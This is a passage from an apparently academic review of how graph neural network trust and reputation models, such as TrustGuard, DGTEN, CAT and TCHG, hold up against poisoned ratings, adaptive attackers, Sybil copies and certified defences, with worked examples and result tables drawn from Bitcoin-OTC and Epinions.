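Weighting all snapshots equally limits the damage from a sudden burst of false ratings, does nothing against a campaign spread evenly over time, and increases the harm from a few false ratings placed in otherwise empty snapshots. In the last row, five false ratings do more harm than 12 do in either of the other rows, because each is the only evidence about Chloe in its period. Many real participants are exposed to this, since someone with six ratings, about the average on Bitcoin-OTC, has at least four empty snapshots out of ten.

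TrustGuard's attention might correct for the thin campaign by giving quiet periods little weight, but the published tests don't show whether it does. A direct test would keep the number of false ratings fixed, vary how many snapshots contain them, and compare the learned weights with equal weights.

### How wide should a snapshot be?

Snapshots that cover long periods hide the order of events within them, while shorter ones contain few ratings. Bitcoin-OTC's ten snapshots average about 3,560 ratings each, or 0.6 per participant. Monthly snapshots would average about 570, or 0.1 per participant. Usman and Lee add that long sequences of snapshots are harder to train on, because the gradients that guide training can shrink as they pass back through many steps.

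Snapshot width also affects TrustGuard's similarity filter, which can't reduce the weight of a participant's only rater in a snapshot. Narrower snapshots leave more participants with only one rater, so intervals short enough to expose a fast on-off attacker would also make the filter ineffective for many victims.

Snapshots could instead contain equal numbers of ratings, which would make them short in busy periods and long in quiet ones. Wang and colleagues prefer fixed intervals, which they consider better suited to learning patterns over time. Equal counts would confine a large burst of false ratings to a few snapshots, but would also let attackers influence where each snapshot begins and ends.

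Other snapshot models use a gated recurrent unit, a network component that carries a running summary from one snapshot to the next. MATA combines this unit with attention and a reputation module. In their comparison of trust models, Usman and Lee describe MATA as partially robust and note that its reputation module needs manual tuning.

### DGTEN's correction for sudden change

DGTEN first marks each snapshot's position with learned numbers, a bell-shaped curve and a term that peaks in the middle of the sequence. It then prepares the embeddings for attention with learned quadratic curves instead of the linear transformations TrustGuard uses, so it can represent changes in trust that speed up or level off. Finally, it applies attention, in which each snapshot can draw only on itself and earlier ones.

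The last step uses a differential equation, which describes how a quantity changes continuously, to account for change between snapshots. Let $z^{struct}$ be a participant's embedding from one snapshot alone and $z^{temp}$ the embedding that attention produces from the history. The difference, $r = z^{struct} - z^{temp}$, is what the history didn't predict. DGTEN fits a smooth curve $\hat h$ to these differences over time and adds it back:

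$$Z = z^{temp} + \hat h = z^{struct} + (\hat h - r).$$

In the second form, if the curve fits the differences perfectly, $\hat h$ equals $r$. The history then cancels out, leaving only the embedding from the current snapshot, so there is no dilution. Training pushes the model toward this result because Usman and Lee penalize the squared gap between $\hat h$ and $r$, with a weight of 0.3 relative to the main prediction error.

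A burst of false ratings would produce the kind of sudden difference that this step restores, although DGTEN's filter acts earlier and may remove some of the false ratings, and a smooth curve won't reproduce every jump. The design should help with genuine changes in behaviour, but it gives no obvious protection against fabricated ones. The published attack results compare DGTEN with its filter on and off, so they don't isolate the effect of the temporal layers.

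### How CAT uses context

Four of TrustGuard's five developers also worked on CAT. CAT uses data from consumer-review sites, where people rate products and mark other reviewers as trusted, and it treats each product category as a context. The version of Epinions used in its tests has 9,163 users, 265,189 product ratings, 311,158 trust links and 25 categories.

Before training, CAT builds its starting embeddings from user-item-category-item-user paths, which connect users who review items in the same category. If Ana reviews a camera and Dev reviews a laptop, the electronics category connects them even if they have never rated the same product. CAT then runs one round of message passing, with learned weights for each type of neighbour (users or items) and for each neighbour within a type. It encodes time gaps with a cosine function instead of using snapshots.

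For its predictions, CAT represents each category by the average embedding of the products in it. It predicts trust from one user to another within each category and combines the results:

$$p_{i \to j} = \sum_k g_k\, p_{i \to j}^{(k)},$$

where the learned weights $g_k$ add up to 1. If Ana's predicted trust in Dev is 0.9 for electronics and 0.3 for clothing, and the two weights are 0.6 and 0.4, her overall trust is 0.66.

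The CAT team suggests that a site could use the separate predictions to warn users or restrict someone's activity in one category. But the data record only overall trust, so nobody can check whether the 0.3 for clothing is right. The team illustrates the idea with two pairs of users and does not measure how accurate the category predictions are.

The product ratings matter for robustness because they are a second record, which attackers leave intact if they add only false trust links. The Bitcoin datasets have no comparable record.

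### Three attacks on CAT

*CAT* reports three kinds of attack that poison the training data. The trust-oriented attack is collaborative bad-mouthing, carried out with TrustGuard's method. The graph-oriented attack is T-Spear, a published attack on graph models that use exact timestamps. The T-Spear attacker uses a surrogate model to choose false links, without knowing the target model's design or querying it. The third attack is adaptive and is designed to make two categories look alike.

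The main score is mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each real trust link, the model ranks the true pair against 100 random pairs of unlinked users. A true pair ranked first scores 1, second 0.5 and tenth 0.1, and MRR is the average. The table gives the clean scores and each model's largest relative loss when the false links numbered 5% to 20% of the real ones. Observed users appear in the training data, and unobserved users don't.

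| | Users | Medley | TrustGuard | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean MRR | observed | 0.476 | 0.496 | 0.603 |
| Clean MRR | unobserved | 0.198 | 0.257 | 0.408 |
| Loss, trust-oriented | observed | 14.34% | 8.62% | 0.95% |
| Loss, trust-oriented | unobserved | 13.34% | 12.49% | 4.63% |
| Loss, graph-oriented | observed | 7.75% | 5.87% | 3.39% |
| Loss, graph-oriented | unobserved | 12.23% | 10.97% | 5.49% |

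Medley's losses are the best evidence here on whether timing limits the damage. It uses the exact time of every rating but has no filter, and it lost more than the other two models in every row, so precise timing alone isn't enough to protect a model. It might still help a little, but the attack tests include no static model for comparison.

CAT lost the least, and a further experiment suggests that its second record is part of the reason. The team disabled parts of the model and applied the graph-oriented attack with 10% false links. Using categories made the model more robust, and handling different node types helped more. A cosine-similarity filter, similar to TrustGuard's, helped only slightly.

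The trust-oriented attack, however, was a weak test of CAT. With 15% false links, CAT's MRR for observed users rose to 0.614, above its score on the clean graph. The team found that the false links had joined the network's 100 separate pieces into two, which lets information travel more easily. A similar effect may explain DGTEN's gain under attack on Bitcoin-Alpha.

*CAT* also doesn't specify whether the injected links, which it describes as malicious trust relationships, carry a distrust label. If they don't, the attack is closer to false praise than to bad-mouthing. These datasets contain trust links but no distrust links, and random unlinked pairs stand in for distrust. Using random pairs makes the task easier than fraud detection, because most strangers on a review site are not dishonest.

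T-Spear did less harm to Medley and TrustGuard than the simpler attack in all four comparisons. The team suspects that T-Spear's surrogate model resembles CAT more than it resembles Medley or TrustGuard. T-Spear's rules for keeping false links inconspicuous also limit the damage. These results therefore don't show that Medley and TrustGuard would withstand a calculated attack that was better matched to them.

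### Blurring the categories

The adaptive attack targets product ratings instead of trust links. The attacker picks two categories at random, selects very active reviewers from one, and has them rate random products in the other, with timestamps spread evenly over the whole history. With false ratings equal to 5% of the original links, CAT's MRR fell from 0.603 to 0.586 for observed users and from 0.408 to 0.389 for unobserved ones. The largest losses at any budget were 3.72% for observed users and 8.33% for unobserved ones, more than under either of the other attacks.

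The team credits the learned category weights with limiting the damage. A version of CAT without them lost up to 11.45% for observed users and 9.77% for unobserved ones. But both versions' losses appear to be measured from the full model's clean scores, since those are the only clean scores listed with them. In CAT's separate ablation on clean data, removing the learned weights already lowers MRR to 0.564 for observed users and 0.386 for unobserved ones. Under the adaptive attack with 5% false ratings, the reduced version scores 0.575 for observed users, higher than its clean score of 0.564.

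The reduced version's losses shrink to about 5.4% and 4.6% if they are measured against its own clean scores. On that measure, the learned weights would still help with observed users, but the full model would lose more than the reduced one on unobserved users. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the weights make CAT more robust in general.

A determined attacker could probably do more damage. Two random categories out of 25 may have little effect on the final prediction, and an attacker with a surrogate model could look for the ones that matter most. None of the three attacks poisons the trust links and the product ratings together.

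Attackers could also exploit CAT's preference for recent activity. On Epinions, CAT uses only each participant's 30 most recent interactions. On clean data, using these instead of a random 30 raises MRR from 0.591 to 0.603 for observed users and from 0.374 to 0.408 for unobserved ones. But 30 newer false links could displace all of a victim's honest interactions from the calculation. The trust-oriented test gives false links timestamps that follow the same pattern as the real ones, so it doesn't cover an attack concentrated just before the prediction.

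### Three kinds of evidence in TCHG

Liao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *TCHG*, divide the evidence about a possible trust relationship into three parts and use each differently. Entity reliability describes the source of a message through measures such as how many trust links the person has received and how long they have been active. Behaviour covers the products both people have rated, gaps in activity and sudden changes in their ratings. Context covers the time, the product category and recent activity nearby.

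The message from participant $i$ to participant $j$ is

$$m_{ij} = g_E \cdot \rho_B \cdot (h_i W^C), \qquad g_E = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\tau - 0.45)/0.20}}.$$

The gate $g_E$ depends on the source's reliability $\tau$, which lies between 0 and 1. The factor $\rho_B$ weakens messages linked to unusual behaviour. Context determines $W^C$, a mixture of four learned transformations.

Liao and colleagues describe the gate as deciding whether to admit a message, but it never closes completely. It lets through about 10% of the message from a source with a reliability of 0, and 94% from a source with a reliability of 1. Large groups of liars can exploit this. If 12 liars with gates of 0.1 join six honest sources with gates of 0.9, and all else is equal, gating cuts the liars' share of the total weight from 67% to 18%. But TCHG divides the sum by the number of sources, so the liars also shrink the honest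 contribution to a third of its former size.

The gate also relies on the record that attackers write to. False trust links can increase the number of links a dishonest account has received, which may also raise its estimated reliability.

TCHG keeps a separate memory for each kind of evidence, and each fades at its own rate. The half-life of entity reliability is six times that of context and three times that of behaviour. A long memory retains years of honest activity through a sudden burst of false evidence, but it also retains any false evidence that enters it.

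On clean Epinions data, removing the memories lowered TCHG's MRR for observed users from 0.717 to 0.610, and giving all three memories the same speed lowered it to 0.599. Removing CAT's time encoding lowered its MRR from 0.603 to 0.558 for observed users and, more sharply, from 0.408 to 0.244 for unobserved newcomers. These ablations are good evidence that time helps prediction, but they don't measure resistance to poisoning because they involve no attack.

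### Higher scores, mixed losses

Liao and colleagues compared TCHG with CAT on Epinions, which they poisoned with the same two broad types of attack as the CAT team. They trained on the earliest 70% or 80% of the trust links. The table lists the lowest MRR under each attack as false links ranged from 5% to 20% of the real ones, with the relative loss in brackets.

| Training share | Users | Model | Clean MRR | Trust-oriented | Graph-oriented |
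|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | observed | CAT | 0.603 | 0.585 (2.97%) | 0.587 (2.60%) |
| 70% | observed | TCHG | 0.717 | 0.634 (11.56%) | 0.615 (14.24%) |
| 70% | unobserved | CAT | 0.405 | 0.294 (27.51%) | 0.369 (8.97%) |
| 70% | unobserved | TCHG | 0.477 | 0.428 (10.32%) | 0.406 (14.83%) |
| 80% | observed | CAT | 0.676 | 0.633 (6.30%) | 0.636 (5.90%) |
| 80% | observed | TCHG | 0.881 | 0.849 (3.62%) | 0.839 (4.81%) |
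| 80% | unobserved | CAT | 0.428 | 0.323 (24.66%) | 0.383 (10.46%) |
| 80% | unobserved | TCHG | 0.702 | 0.561 (20.09%) | 0.628 (10.47%) |

TCHG scored higher than CAT at every level of attack. But each model had the smaller relative loss in four of the eight comparisons, although in one of CAT's four the difference was only 0.01 percentage points. Liao and colleagues claim that TCHG has better absolute scores under attack, not that its losses are uniformly smaller. An operator choosing between the two would still prefer TCHG on these figures, because the score under attack matters more in use than the relative loss.

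TCHG's lead over CAT can shrink quickly, though. For observed users with 70% of the data, it falls from 0.114 to 0.028 with 20% graph-oriented false links.

More history doesn't reliably reduce the damage from attacks, even within a single dataset. Liao and colleagues suggest that a richer history makes TCHG more stable, and its losses for observed users do fall sharply when the training share rises from 70% to 80%. But for unobserved users, its loss under the trust-oriented attack nearly doubles, from 10.32% to 20.09%, and CAT's losses for observed users more than double under both attacks.

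CAT's results also differ between the two papers. Its own team reports a loss of 4.63% for unobserved users under the trust-oriented attack, with 70% of the data used for training. Liao and colleagues report 27.51% with the same training share and type of attack. The clean scores are almost identical, 0.408 and 0.405, so poor training probably doesn't explain the gap. The two teams may have created the false links differently. They also define unobserved users differently, since Liao and colleagues include pairs in which only one person is new or lacks history. Until someone runs both versions of the attack on the same code, neither figure reliably measures CAT's robustness.

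Newcomers, the unobserved users, fare worse in both papers. Their relative loss was larger in 12 of 14 comparisons across all the models, attacks and training shares in the last two tables.

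## What protects a model from attackers who imitate honest participants?

The defences described so far look for traces that false ratings tend to leave, such as a link between dissimilar people or a sudden burst of activity. An attacker who knows about the defence can avoid leaving them. In tests against such attackers, general graph defences gave much less protection than the original papers had reported. Other approaches try to make imitation harder, limit how much a few ratings can change, or compute trust outward from one chosen person. These can work, but they usually discard some of the information that made the graph useful.

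### How Eli could pass the filter

TrustGuard and DGTEN calculate similarity from recorded ratings, and anyone with an account can add more. Suppose, for simplicity, that an embedding only lists which of six traders a person has rated, with 1 for trust and 0 for no rating. Chloe trusts the first four, so her list is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). Eli trusts the first and the last two, so his is (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), and its cosine similarity with Chloe's is $1/(2\sqrt{3})$, or 0.29. If he then files trust ratings for the other three traders, the similarity rises to $4/(2\sqrt{6})$, or 0.82, whether or not those ratings are accurate.

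In the earlier example with four raters, Eli's cosine with Chloe was 0.2, which left him with no weight in TrustGuard and 2% in DGTEN. If he raised it to 0.82, he would get about a third of the weight in TrustGuard. In DGTEN he would get 25%, about as much as Ben, if his Jaccard similarity also rose to 0.5. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because any threshold that excluded Eli would also exclude Dev, whose cosine with Chloe is only 0.8. Real embeddings combine much more information, so imitation would take more ratings and probably some trial runs on a surrogate model.

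Usman and Lee criticise earlier defences for using fixed similarity thresholds, which attackers can get around by mimicking homophily. DGTEN's own thresholds are also fixed once tuned for a dataset, so the criticism applies to it too. Wang and colleagues describe TrustGuard's filter as heuristic and call for a defence with theoretical guarantees, though they don't discuss faked similarity. Tightening either filter would discard more honest ratings between dissimilar people without stopping a good imitator.

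Attackers who resemble one another can also do more harm as a group. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability Analysis of Signed Graphs under Structural Perturbations*, calculated how far changed ratings move a person's embedding in a simple model that adds up the neighbours' features, with a plus for trust and a minus for distrust. For Chloe, the expected squared shift is

$$\sum_{v} \delta_v^2 K_{vv} + 2\sum_{v<v'} \delta_v\,\delta_{v'}\,K_{vv'},$$

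where $\delta_v$ is the change in the rating between $v$ and Chloe, and $K_{vv'}$ measures how closely the features of $v$ and $v'$ agree on average. A new distrust rating has $\delta_v = -1$. Ten of them from unrelated accounts with features of length 1 give a squared shift of 10. Ten from identical accounts give 100, so Chloe's embedding moves about three times as far. TrustGuard and DGTEN use weighted averages instead of sums, which changes the numbers, but matching messages still reinforce one another where unrelated ones partly cancel.

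### When the attacker knows the defence

The best-known test of this kind is *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* by Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023). Before running any experiments, they sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven to attack. The seven included GNNGuard, which TrustGuard's filter closely resembles.

Most of the original papers tested their defences with non-adaptive attacks, in which researchers work out which changes would most damage an undefended network and then apply the same changes to the defended one. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence and optimised the changes against it.

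Some defences took little work to break. Jaccard-GCN deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features before training, so the attacker only has to consider links that the filter would keep. A first working attack took about half an hour. Hard thresholds can hide useful gradients, because a small change to a discarded link has no effect on the output. The attackers therefore turned such thresholds off while searching for changes, then restored them to measure the damage.

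The researchers measured robustness by how much a model outperformed a classifier that ignores the graph, over a range of attack sizes. This measure was 40% lower on average under adaptive attacks than under non-adaptive ones. Almost half the defences did worse than an undefended network under the strongest attacks, and most of the others made little difference, even though the researchers had retuned the defences to make them more robust.

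The 40% figure doesn't apply directly to TrustGuard because it comes from experiments that classified nodes in two citation networks, where attackers could delete links as well as add them. Deletion was especially effective against GNNGuard, but someone with an ordinary account on a trading site can't delete other people's ratings. However, participants in the Bitcoin records have no features of their own, so an attacker there can alter the evidence that the filter uses. CAT was tested against an adaptive attack, but the published tests of TrustGuard and DGTEN don't include one.

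*GPromptShield* (2026) attributes the weakness to using hand-picked properties to tell false links from real ones, because attackers can add only links that have the right property. It describes an alternative by Li and colleagues, who train a detector on artificially generated attack links and treat such links as unlike anything in the original data. This avoids choosing one property in advance, but the detector still learns from particular attacks, and a careful imitator chooses links that are as ordinary as possible.

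Published attacks can also look stronger than they are. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) retested several widely used attacks in which the attacker has partial knowledge. It found that differences in test procedure alone could produce inconsistent or overstated results, and that the attacks were less effective against nodes with many links. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) adds that real attackers may not be able to change any link they choose. A fair adaptive test of TrustGuard would therefore give the attacker full knowledge of the filter but limit it to adding ratings from accounts it could plausibly control.

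### What if some lies cost more than others?

A new account may cost an attacker almost nothing, while an old account with a good reputation is expensive, yet attack budgets usually count every change equally. *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?* (Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim, 2026) studies what happens when these costs differ. Its task is fraud detection, labelling each node as fraudulent or honest, rather than predicting trust between two people.

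The graphs have several types of link, called relations. For example, two reviews might be linked because they share an author or concern the same product. Each fraudster has a limited budget. Adding a link in a given relation uses one amount of it, and removing a link to an accomplice uses another. The fraudsters act only after the detectors have trained on clean data, so these are evasion attacks, not poisoning.

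Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim compare each graph detector with a graph-free counterpart, the same kind of learner using only the node's own features. They say a detector is in a trust trap if the graph helps it on clean data but stops helping, or does harm, under the worst attack. Graph models trained on clean data performed worse than their counterparts in 58 of 90 combinations of dataset, model and attack setting.

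The table gives AUC for one setting, where each fraudster has a budget of 2 and the relation most closely tied to identity is easy to manipulate. R-GCN is a graph neural network with separate weights for each relation, and its graph-free counterpart is a plain neural network.

| Dataset | No graph | R-GCN, clean | R-GCN, attacked | GNNGuard-style, attacked | Adversarially trained R-GCN, attacked |
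|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi (reviews) | 0.836 | 0.915 | 0.043 | 0.169 | 0.679 |
| Amazon (reviews) | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.739 | 0.912 | 0.892 |
| S-FFSD (simulated card payments) | 0.788 | 0.878 | 0.325 | 0.567 | 0.686 |
| Tolokers (crowd workers) | 0.740 | 0.811 | 0.649 | 0.637 | 0.734 |
| FDCompCN (listed companies) | 0.715 | 0.631 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.229 |

After the attack, R-GCN had an AUC of 0.043, which means it nearly always ranked fraudsters as less suspicious than honest nodes. The GNNGuard-style filter helped on most of the five datasets, sometimes a lot, but the detector still scored below its graph-free counterpart on all of them.

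The last column shows adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model while training it. Each round looks for the most harmful changes the attacker could afford and then adjusts the weights to give the right answers despite them:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\hat G \in \Phi(G;\Delta)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\hat G)\big).$$

On YelpChi, this raised the AUC under attack from 0.043 to 0.679 but lowered it on clean data from 0.915 to 0.866. The graph-free model still did better under attack, with an AUC of 0.836. The protection also depends on the quality of the attacks used. A tree-based detector trained in a similar way had appeared to be the strongest baseline, but when the researchers tried a more exhaustive search, it fell below its graph-free counterpart on three datasets.

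Adversarial training is less suited to poisoned histories because the developer has to start from a record with trustworthy answers, add attacks to it, and train the model to keep giving those answers. If the record already contains a false report, the model learns to keep giving answers based on that report too.

### Ignoring links when there are too few of them

Isolated nodes are especially vulnerable to false links. In FDCompCN, between 70% and 91% of the fraudulent firms have no neighbours in a given relation. When a detector averages over neighbours, one false link to such a firm determines the entire average, while the same link to a firm with nine neighbours contributes a tenth of it. Newcomers to a trading site are similarly vulnerable when they receive their first rating.

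Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim propose a degree gate, which ignores a relation for any node with fewer than $\tau$ links in it. An attacker with $d$ links must add $\tau - d$ more before the relation counts. They prove that, in a simplified model, a gate can beat any choice of weights for the relation when part of the population is isolated on it. This requires that the attacker can neither add enough links to open the gate nor delete enough to close it for well-connected nodes. On real graphs, the conditions held for only two of the 17 relations they tested. Gating raised AUC by up to 0.021 on one and 0.061 on the other, while a badly chosen gate on other relations lowered it by up to 0.022.

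A gate would be easy to add to a trust model, but the attacks in the TrustGuard and DGTEN papers would meet its threshold of $\tau$ ratings for many victims. They give each victim as many false ratings as it has links, so any victim with at least $\tau$ links would pass. The gate would also withhold the ratings of honest newcomers, whose predictions are already the weakest. It only makes sense if ratings are hard to fake.

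Prices also suggest which relation an operator should protect. To a first approximation, the danger from false links in relation $r$ grows with

$$\frac{w_r}{c_r\, d_r},$$

where $w_r$ is the weight the detector gives the relation, $c_r$ the price of a false link and $d_r$ the usual number of links. With a weight of 0.6, a price of 1 and four links per node, the value is 0.15. Raising the price to 5 lowers it to 0.03. For a linear detector, a fuller version of this measure identified the best relation to protect in 15 of 16 cases. For a tree-based detector it did so on only two of five graphs.

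The complete defence, CARS-D, considers three candidates: the graph-free detector, one that uses selected relations, and one with gates. It attacks all three on labelled validation data and keeps the one that does best. CARS-D was never significantly worse than ignoring the graph, mostly because it chose the graph-free detector in 82% of 225 selections. On the real graphs, testing every subset of relations on the validation data worked equally well. Prices mattered more on synthetic graphs with four to 12 relations, where CARS-D gained 0.112 in AUC over the graph-free detector, compared with 0.076 when the same method ignored price differences.

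All the prices are assumptions. When Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim simulated 40 defenders who misjudged them, 11 scored below the graph-free detector, one of them by 0.673. Defenders can't ignore the graph on the Bitcoin records, which contain nothing else. A site with product ratings, purchase records or verified identities could use those instead.

### Repairing the signs does not recover the truth

Sign-flipping attacks often reduce the structural balance of signed networks, which gives defenses another regularity to use. However, Zhou and colleagues found that changing signs back until the network was balanced again usually made predictions worse.

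Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all trust one another, and an attacker turns the rating between Ben and Chloe into distrust. The triangle is now unbalanced because it has one distrust edge. Changing any one of the three ratings would balance it again, since a triangle with two distrust edges also counts as balanced, but only changing the rating between Ben and Chloe back to trust recovers the original ratings.

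On Bitcoin-OTC with 20% of the signs flipped, the repair raised the share of balanced triangles from 9% to 93%. But the share of signs that matched the original record fell from 80% to 65%, and AUC fell from 0.698 to 0.669. Across four datasets and two attack sizes, the repair improved AUC in only one of eight cases, by less than half a point.

Their alternative, BA-SGCL, uses a more balanced version of the network during training without treating it as the truth. It learns a probability of flipping each sign, chosen to raise the balance degree, and flips a limited number of the likeliest ones. The encoder, the part of the model that computes embeddings, then processes both the poisoned network and the balanced version. For each person $u$, training pushes the following ratio towards 1:

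$$\frac{\exp(z_1^u \cdot z_2^u/\tau)}{\sum_{v} \exp(z_1^u \cdot z_2^v/\tau)}.$$

Here $z_1^u$ and $z_2^u$ are the person's embeddings from the two versions, and the constant $\tau$ (unrelated to the gate's threshold) controls how sharply the ratio responds to differences. A high ratio means that Chloe's two embeddings match each other better than they match anyone else's. Training with this kind of comparison is called contrastive learning. The model joins both embeddings to predict signs, and it also trains on the recorded signs in the usual way.

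The table shows AUC on the Bitcoin records with 20% of the training signs flipped. SDGCN is the encoder that BA-SGCL uses, tested by itself, and UGCL is another contrastive model for signed networks.

| Dataset | Attack | SDGCN | UGCL | BA-SGCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-Alpha | none | 0.859 | 0.865 | 0.894 |
| Bitcoin-Alpha | balance-attack | 0.693 | 0.725 | 0.747 |
| Bitcoin-Alpha | FlipAttack | 0.625 | 0.630 | 0.674 |
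| Bitcoin-OTC | none | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.910 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | balance-attack | 0.730 | 0.766 | 0.792 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | FlipAttack | 0.673 | 0.703 | 0.722 |

BA-SGCL's lead over its own encoder grows under attack in all four comparisons. On Bitcoin-OTC, for instance, it rises from 0.026 on clean data to 0.062 under balance-attack. This is better evidence of robustness than DGTEN's lead over TrustGuard, which mostly shrank. A control that flipped signs at random rather than to increase balance did consistently worse, so the balancing seems to help.

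Zhou and colleagues describe BA-SGCL's losses as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The model lost between 13% and 25% of its clean AUC. Its macro-F1 on Bitcoin-Alpha fell from 0.778 to 0.575 under balance-attack and to 0.539 under FlipAttack.

Neither attack in these tests takes BA-SGCL into account, and an adaptive attacker could change ratings without changing the balance degree. If someone reverses every rating that Chloe gave or received, exactly two signs change in each triangle that includes her. This leaves each triangle's balance unchanged, so the balance degree stays the same even though her whole history now means the opposite.

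Reversing a person's whole record would require access to the site's database. But an experiment by Zhang and Zhang suggests that harmful changes needn't reduce balance. On a synthetic network with two hostile groups, the changes that moved embeddings most tended to create trust within groups and distrust between them, which makes a network more balanced. They trained their predictor on clean links, so the experiment tested evasion rather than poisoning. An equivalent poisoning attack on BA-SGCL would be worth trying, because that model's training also pushes toward greater balance.

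### What a certificate promises

Attacks can show that a defence fails but not that it works, because a better attack might exist. A certificate proves that no attack within a stated limit can change a given prediction. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that attacks give an upper bound on a model's robustness, while certificates usually give a lower bound.

A poisoning certificate has to cover the effect of false ratings on both training and prediction. Partitioned training is one way to get such a certificate. The operator sorts the ratings into separate groups by a fixed rule that depends only on who rated whom, trains one model per group, and combines their predictions by vote. Each model must also predict using only its own group's ratings. A false rating then affects one group and can change at most one vote.

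Suppose 50 models vote on whether Ana will trust Chloe, and trust wins by 40 to 10. An attacker with 14 false ratings could change the result to 26 to 24 at most, so trust would still win. With $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the other label, the number of false ratings the vote can withstand is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

If at most 14 ratings are false, the prediction is the same as it would have been without them, whether or not the attacker imitated honest participants. The operator therefore doesn't need to know which ratings are false.

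Randomised smoothing gets a similar result by deleting ratings at random. The operator keeps each rating with probability $p$, trains a model on what remains, and repeats this many times. All $r$ false ratings disappear from a run with probability $(1-p)^r$, and such a run is exactly what the honest record would have produced. If a share $q$ of the runs predict trust, the majority on the honest record must also predict trust as long as

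$$(1-p)^r > 2(1-q).$$

With 99% of the runs in agreement, keeping one rating in five certifies the prediction against 17 added false ratings, and keeping half certifies it against only five. (An operator who estimates $q$ from a limited number of runs also has to allow for sampling error.)

These limits are small compared with the attacks in the trust literature. An attack on Chloe alone with 12 false ratings would fall within the limit of 14 or 17. But every false rating in the record counts towards the limit, including those about other people, because any of them could affect a learned weight. Bad-mouthing a tenth of the good participants in Bitcoin-OTC takes roughly 6,050 false ratings. Neither method could withstand that many and still produce a useful trust model. Partitioned training would need at least 12,101 groups, even with a unanimous vote, and each would contain about three ratings.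 Smoothing at 99% agreement would have to train on fewer than 30 ratings per run.

These simple bounds assume that every false rating does as much damage as possible, so a certificate tailored to a particular model can be tighter. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim calculate certificates for fraud detectors that cover only changes made after training, but their results show how much tightness varies. The worst possible AUC lies between a certified minimum and the lowest value that any attack achieved. For graph models with non-linear steps trained on clean data, the gap between these two values was wider than 0.05 in 17 of 20 cases. For detectors chosen by CARS-D, it was at most 0.01 in 15 of 20, no doubt partly because many of those detectors ignore the graph.

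A certificate doesn't make a prediction correct. If the honest ratings point to the wrong answer, the certificate guarantees that the answer stays wrong.

### Why copies defeat a symmetric score

Where accounts are free, an attacker can copy the whole market instead of imitating just a few honest participants. Cheng and Friedman showed in 2005 that this defeats a large class of reputation systems, those that use symmetric reputation functions. These functions calculate everyone's score from the pattern of ratings alone, without giving any particular person a special role. If two people swap places in the graph, they swap scores. An average of ratings is symmetric.

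No symmetric function can stop people from improving their rank by creating false identities, unless it gives everyone the same score. To see why, suppose that in the market of five, Ben has the highest score and Eli a lower one. Eli registers five new accounts, one for each trader, and has them rate one another exactly as the originals did. The graph now consists of two identical halves, so a symmetric function must give Ben and his copy the same score. Eli, who started below Ben, now owns an account that ties with him.

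Eli didn't need any ratings from honest people. Since the copied accounts behave exactly like honest ones, a filter that looks for unusual behaviour inside the copy would flag only what it flags in the real market. The attack requires one account per trader and one false rating for each real one. For Bitcoin-OTC, that means 5,881 accounts and 35,592 ratings, which is not many for a script on a site with free registration.

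Graph neural networks are symmetric if everyone's starting numbers are the same or depend only on the pattern of ratings. A network with only three rounds of message passing is also easier to attack, because Eli only has to copy the people within three steps of Ben and the ratings that connect them.

Models such as Guardian, which predict trust from one particular person to another, can still have this problem. Guardian computes the two people's embeddings separately and joins them at the end. If Ben and his copy have the same embedding, Ana gets the same prediction for both, although no chain of ratings connects her to the copy.

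The theorem doesn't apply exactly to every trust model, though. TrustGuard starts from node2vec embeddings, which generally differ between two disconnected copies of the same graph. That breaks the symmetry, but experiments are needed to tell whether it reduces an impostor's predicted trust. Timestamps are a more practical obstacle, because a copier who starts today can't backdate ratings to 2010. If the model uses the full history, matching a long-established trader would take years. The theorem is also about raising one's own rank, so it doesn't show how much false identities can lower Chloe's.

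### Starting from someone in particular

The theorem doesn't apply to a model that gives up symmetry and calculates trust from a chosen source. When Ana wants to know whom to trust, she is the natural source. A rule that follows chains of trust ratings outward from her never reaches the copied market, however large it is, because no honest person has rated any of the copies.

Suppose each trust rating is a pipe whose capacity is the level of trust, and Ana's trust in someone is the largest flow that can reach them from her through the network. Ben trusts Eli at level 1, and no other honest person has rated Eli or any account he controls. Eli can create a thousand accounts and have them rate one another at the maximum level, but any flow from Ana to them has to pass through Ben's rating, so none of them can score above 1, the most Eli could score without them.

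The limit applies to each account separately, so Eli can still have a thousand accounts with a score of 1 each, which matters if the site lets them vote or leave reviews. He can also raise the limit by trading honestly until more people trust him, so the rule makes gaining influence harder but not impossible.

A graph network needs more than Ana as an input to get this protection. In Guardian, everyone who rates Chloe sends her a message, even if no chain leads from Ana to the rater. Marking Ana's node in the starting features would let the model take account of her position, but it wouldn't block the strangers' messages. A designer would have to restrict the messages themselves, for instance by capping each rating's influence at the amount of trust that reaches the rater from Ana. The training data would need the same restriction, since false ratings could otherwise distort the learned weights.

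That design would also require a separate calculation for each trustor, whereas Guardian computes all the embeddings once. And it would bring back the main weakness of the older path-based models, which cannot calculate trust on behalf of a newcomer who has rated nobody.

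## How does a trust model estimate its uncertainty about a participant?

A trust model can assign high uncertainty to a participant when it has little evidence about them. Simple reputation systems do this by counting ratings. DGTEN gives each participant a spread, a list of numbers intended to show how far off their embedding could be. But it averages the neighbours' spreads, so having more raters doesn't in itself reduce the estimated uncertainty. Its published equations also contain nothing that would train the spreads. Some other graph networks do train their uncertainty estimates, but they classify nodes and don't predict who trusts whom.

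### Too little evidence, or an inconsistent trader?

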